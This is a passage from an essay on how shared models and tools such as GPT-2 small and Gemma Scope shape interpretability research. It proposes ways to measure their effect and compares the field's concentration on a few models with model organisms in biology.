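Interpretability had several other reasons to grow in these years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the same month as *Interpretability in the Wild*, and Pythia followed a few months later. A simple comparison of the years before and after *Interpretability in the Wild* would therefore credit GPT-2 small with any growth that came from ChatGPT increasing interest in language models.

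Money and jobs also help explain the field's growth. Grants supported Neuronpedia, the US National Science Foundation funded remote access to large models, and companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind employed interpretability teams. Methods improved too. SAEs became popular in 2023 and could be trained on almost any open model, so they would have led to many new papers even if each group had chosen a different model. The number of capable open models also grew.

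These explanations can overlap with the effect of shared models. A funder may support interpretability because of results on GPT-2 small, and a company may hire somebody who learned the methods on that model. An analysis that subtracts the effect of funding would then also subtract part of the shared model's effect. But the explanations predict somewhat different patterns. Public interest after ChatGPT should have increased work on many models at about the same time, whereas tools for one model should increase work on that model in particular.

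### How to test the effect of Gemma Scope

It is hard to isolate Gemma Scope's effect by comparing work on Gemma 2 with work on similar open models before and after the tools came out, because Gemma 2 was almost as new. Google released the 9B model in June 2024, about a month before Gemma Scope, and the 2B model on the same day as Gemma Scope. Many researchers may have chosen Gemma 2 2B because it was a good new model of a convenient size, rather than because of the tools.

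Gemma 3 would make a better test. It came out in March 2025, nine months before Gemma Scope 2, so researchers had time to adopt it for other reasons. One could count how many interpretability papers used Gemma 3 each month before and after the tools were released. Models of similar size and age, such as OLMo 2 and Qwen3, could serve as the comparison, though Qwen3 only until it had comparable tools of its own. The release of Gemma Scope 2 is a little like the cell lines that moved because a scientist changed jobs, since Google DeepMind would probably have built its tools for Google's models whether or not other researchers already preferred them.

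Another possible test is to compare work on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium before and after Joseph Bloom published his SAEs for GPT-2 small, which had been available for five years by then. The two models have the same design and training data, so general interest in GPT-2 should affect both. However, Bloom may have chosen GPT-2 small because work on it was already growing faster.

In either test, switching between models would be a bigger problem than it was for Furman and Stern. Suppose that before the tools appear, ten papers a month study Gemma 3 and ten study the comparison models. Without the tools, both numbers would have doubled to 20. With them, five teams switch to Gemma, which makes the numbers 25 and 15. The estimated effect is

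(25 / 10) / (15 / 10) ≈ 1.67,

an apparent gain of 67%, though researchers published 40 papers either way. One would therefore have to check the total as well, and look for a fall in work on the models that Gemma might replace.

It would also be worth copying Murray and colleagues' measures by counting authors new to interpretability and papers on new subjects, though even these counts would measure activity more than progress. A better measure of speed would be how soon someone tests a published finding on a second model, and how often the finding holds. If Gemma Scope led to many quick papers that repeated one SAE's errors, the number of papers would rise but this measure would not improve.

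### Does concentration narrow the field?

The teams that switch to Gemma in this example would gain better tools, but fewer people would study other models. Biologists have long worried that funding for favored species biases which organisms researchers study and limits what they discover. Several groups have tried to measure how concentrated biology has become on a few species, and their results at first seem contradictory.

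Dietrich and colleagues studied the journal *Genetics* from 1960 to 2010. They found that model organisms accounted for about half of the articles in the 1960s and 1970s and for 75% from 1990 onward, according to *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms*. In *A Bibliometric History of the Journal GENETICS*, Telis, Lehmann and colleagues (2016) analyzed the journal's titles and abstracts since 1916 and found that the use of the fruit fly *Drosophila* was stable while work on human genetics rose rapidly.

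Critics can also point to grants. *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms* examines US National Science Foundation awards for neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce natural behavior. The share that went to species with well-developed genetic tools, such as flies and zebrafish, grew from 17% in 1997 to almost 28% in 2017. The number of awards for these species stayed roughly constant. Their share grew because the foundation made fewer awards for other species as its budget for this work shrank, so the research became less diverse.

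*The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research*, a much broader analysis, contradicts the critics. It finds that a few model organisms do not dominate biomedical research, and that the variety of organisms has increased substantially since 1975. Its lead author, Peirson (2017), explains in *New research in BioEssays about organism choice in biomedical science* that the project used software to recognize organism names in published papers. The result surprised him because so many philosophers had complained about narrowness in biology. The increase slowed in the 1990s, which he thinks may reflect changes in funding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 1990 US government document listed a core set of species for genome sequencing, so the timing at least fits.

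A field can become more concentrated and more varied at the same time. Suppose that one year's 100 papers include 50 on five model organisms and 50 on ten other species. In a later year there are 400 papers, with 300 on the same five organisms and 100 on 40 other species. The model organisms' share has risen from 50% to 75%, while the number of species studied has tripled from 15 to 45. The share is the relevant figure for someone worried that textbooks generalize from too few animals, but someone worried about neglected species should look at the number of papers on them, which has doubled.

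Where one draws the line around "model organisms" also matters. *Developmental biologists' choice of subjects approximates to a power law* counts the organisms studied in the main developmental biology journals in five years between 1965 and 2005. Interest declined smoothly from the most popular organism to the least, with no gap separating a special group. In the simplest power law, the second organism appears in half as many papers as the first, the third in a third as many, and so on. With 100 organisms, the top five would account for 44% of the papers. Without a gap in the curve, though, a list of thirteen official model organisms would be a cutoff that someone chose, and so would a list of three standard language models.

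None of this shows whether interpretability research is too concentrated on a few models, because the field lacks basic counts of how many studies use each one. Even a large share of studies on GPT-2 small would not be worrying in itself if the number of studies on other models was also growing quickly. The 2026 circuit studies described earlier suggest that the narrow range of tasks is a bigger concern than the narrow range of models.

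The field's concentration on a few models should also be easier to correct than similar concentration in biology. A geneticist who wants to test a result in an unfamiliar species may need years to learn how to breed it and develop the tools. A researcher who has found something in GPT-2 small can often run nearly the same code on Pythia-160M that afternoon. Experiments that depend on SAEs are harder to repeat, but training an SAE for a single layer takes only about a day. The work of testing another model is therefore rarely a good reason for a paper to base a general claim on one small model alone.

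Keeping a variety of resources also has benefits that are hard to predict. Furman and Stern's example is *Thermus aquaticus*, a microbe from Yellowstone's hot springs that had no obvious practical use when ATCC acquired it. More than 15 years after the microbe was discovered, its heat tolerance became essential to PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. Stanford's five retrained versions of GPT-2 are a modest equivalent. Few researchers need extra versions of an outdated model, but later studies of universal neurons, of latents during training and of IOI all depended on them.

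### Were the methods tuned to GPT-2 small?

If researchers adjust a method until it recovers the IOI circuit's name movers, and abandon methods that don't, the methods they keep may be especially good at finding that sort of circuit in a 12-layer model. This happens, even unintentionally, whenever they use the same example to develop and test methods, as they often have with the IOI circuit.

The strongest sign that results on GPT-2 small may not carry over to other models comes from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, where patching every edge did very well on GPT-2 small but badly on Qwen2.5 0.5B. Transcoders also did better relative to SAEs in GPT-2 small than in Gemma 2.

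Neither result proves that anyone tuned a method to GPT-2 small, since both could have the other explanations given earlier. Patching every edge is also a general procedure, and it is practical in GPT-2 small mainly because the model has so few edges. This is a bias toward small models in general, and Pythia-160M would have misled researchers in a similar way.

There is also good evidence for the opposing view. The stepwise gradient method did well on both GPT-2 small and Qwen, and the older techniques for locating components still worked in Chinchilla. Anthropic developed attribution graphs on its own models, so GPT-2 small can't have directly shaped the method.

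A direct test would compare methods developed on GPT-2 small with methods developed on other models, using a new model that played no part in developing either set. If tuning to GPT-2 small is a serious problem, the methods developed on it should lose more accuracy on the new model. The leaderboard for Mueller and colleagues' benchmark already has most of what this test would require, but it uses the same four models for every submission, so methods could become tuned to those as well.
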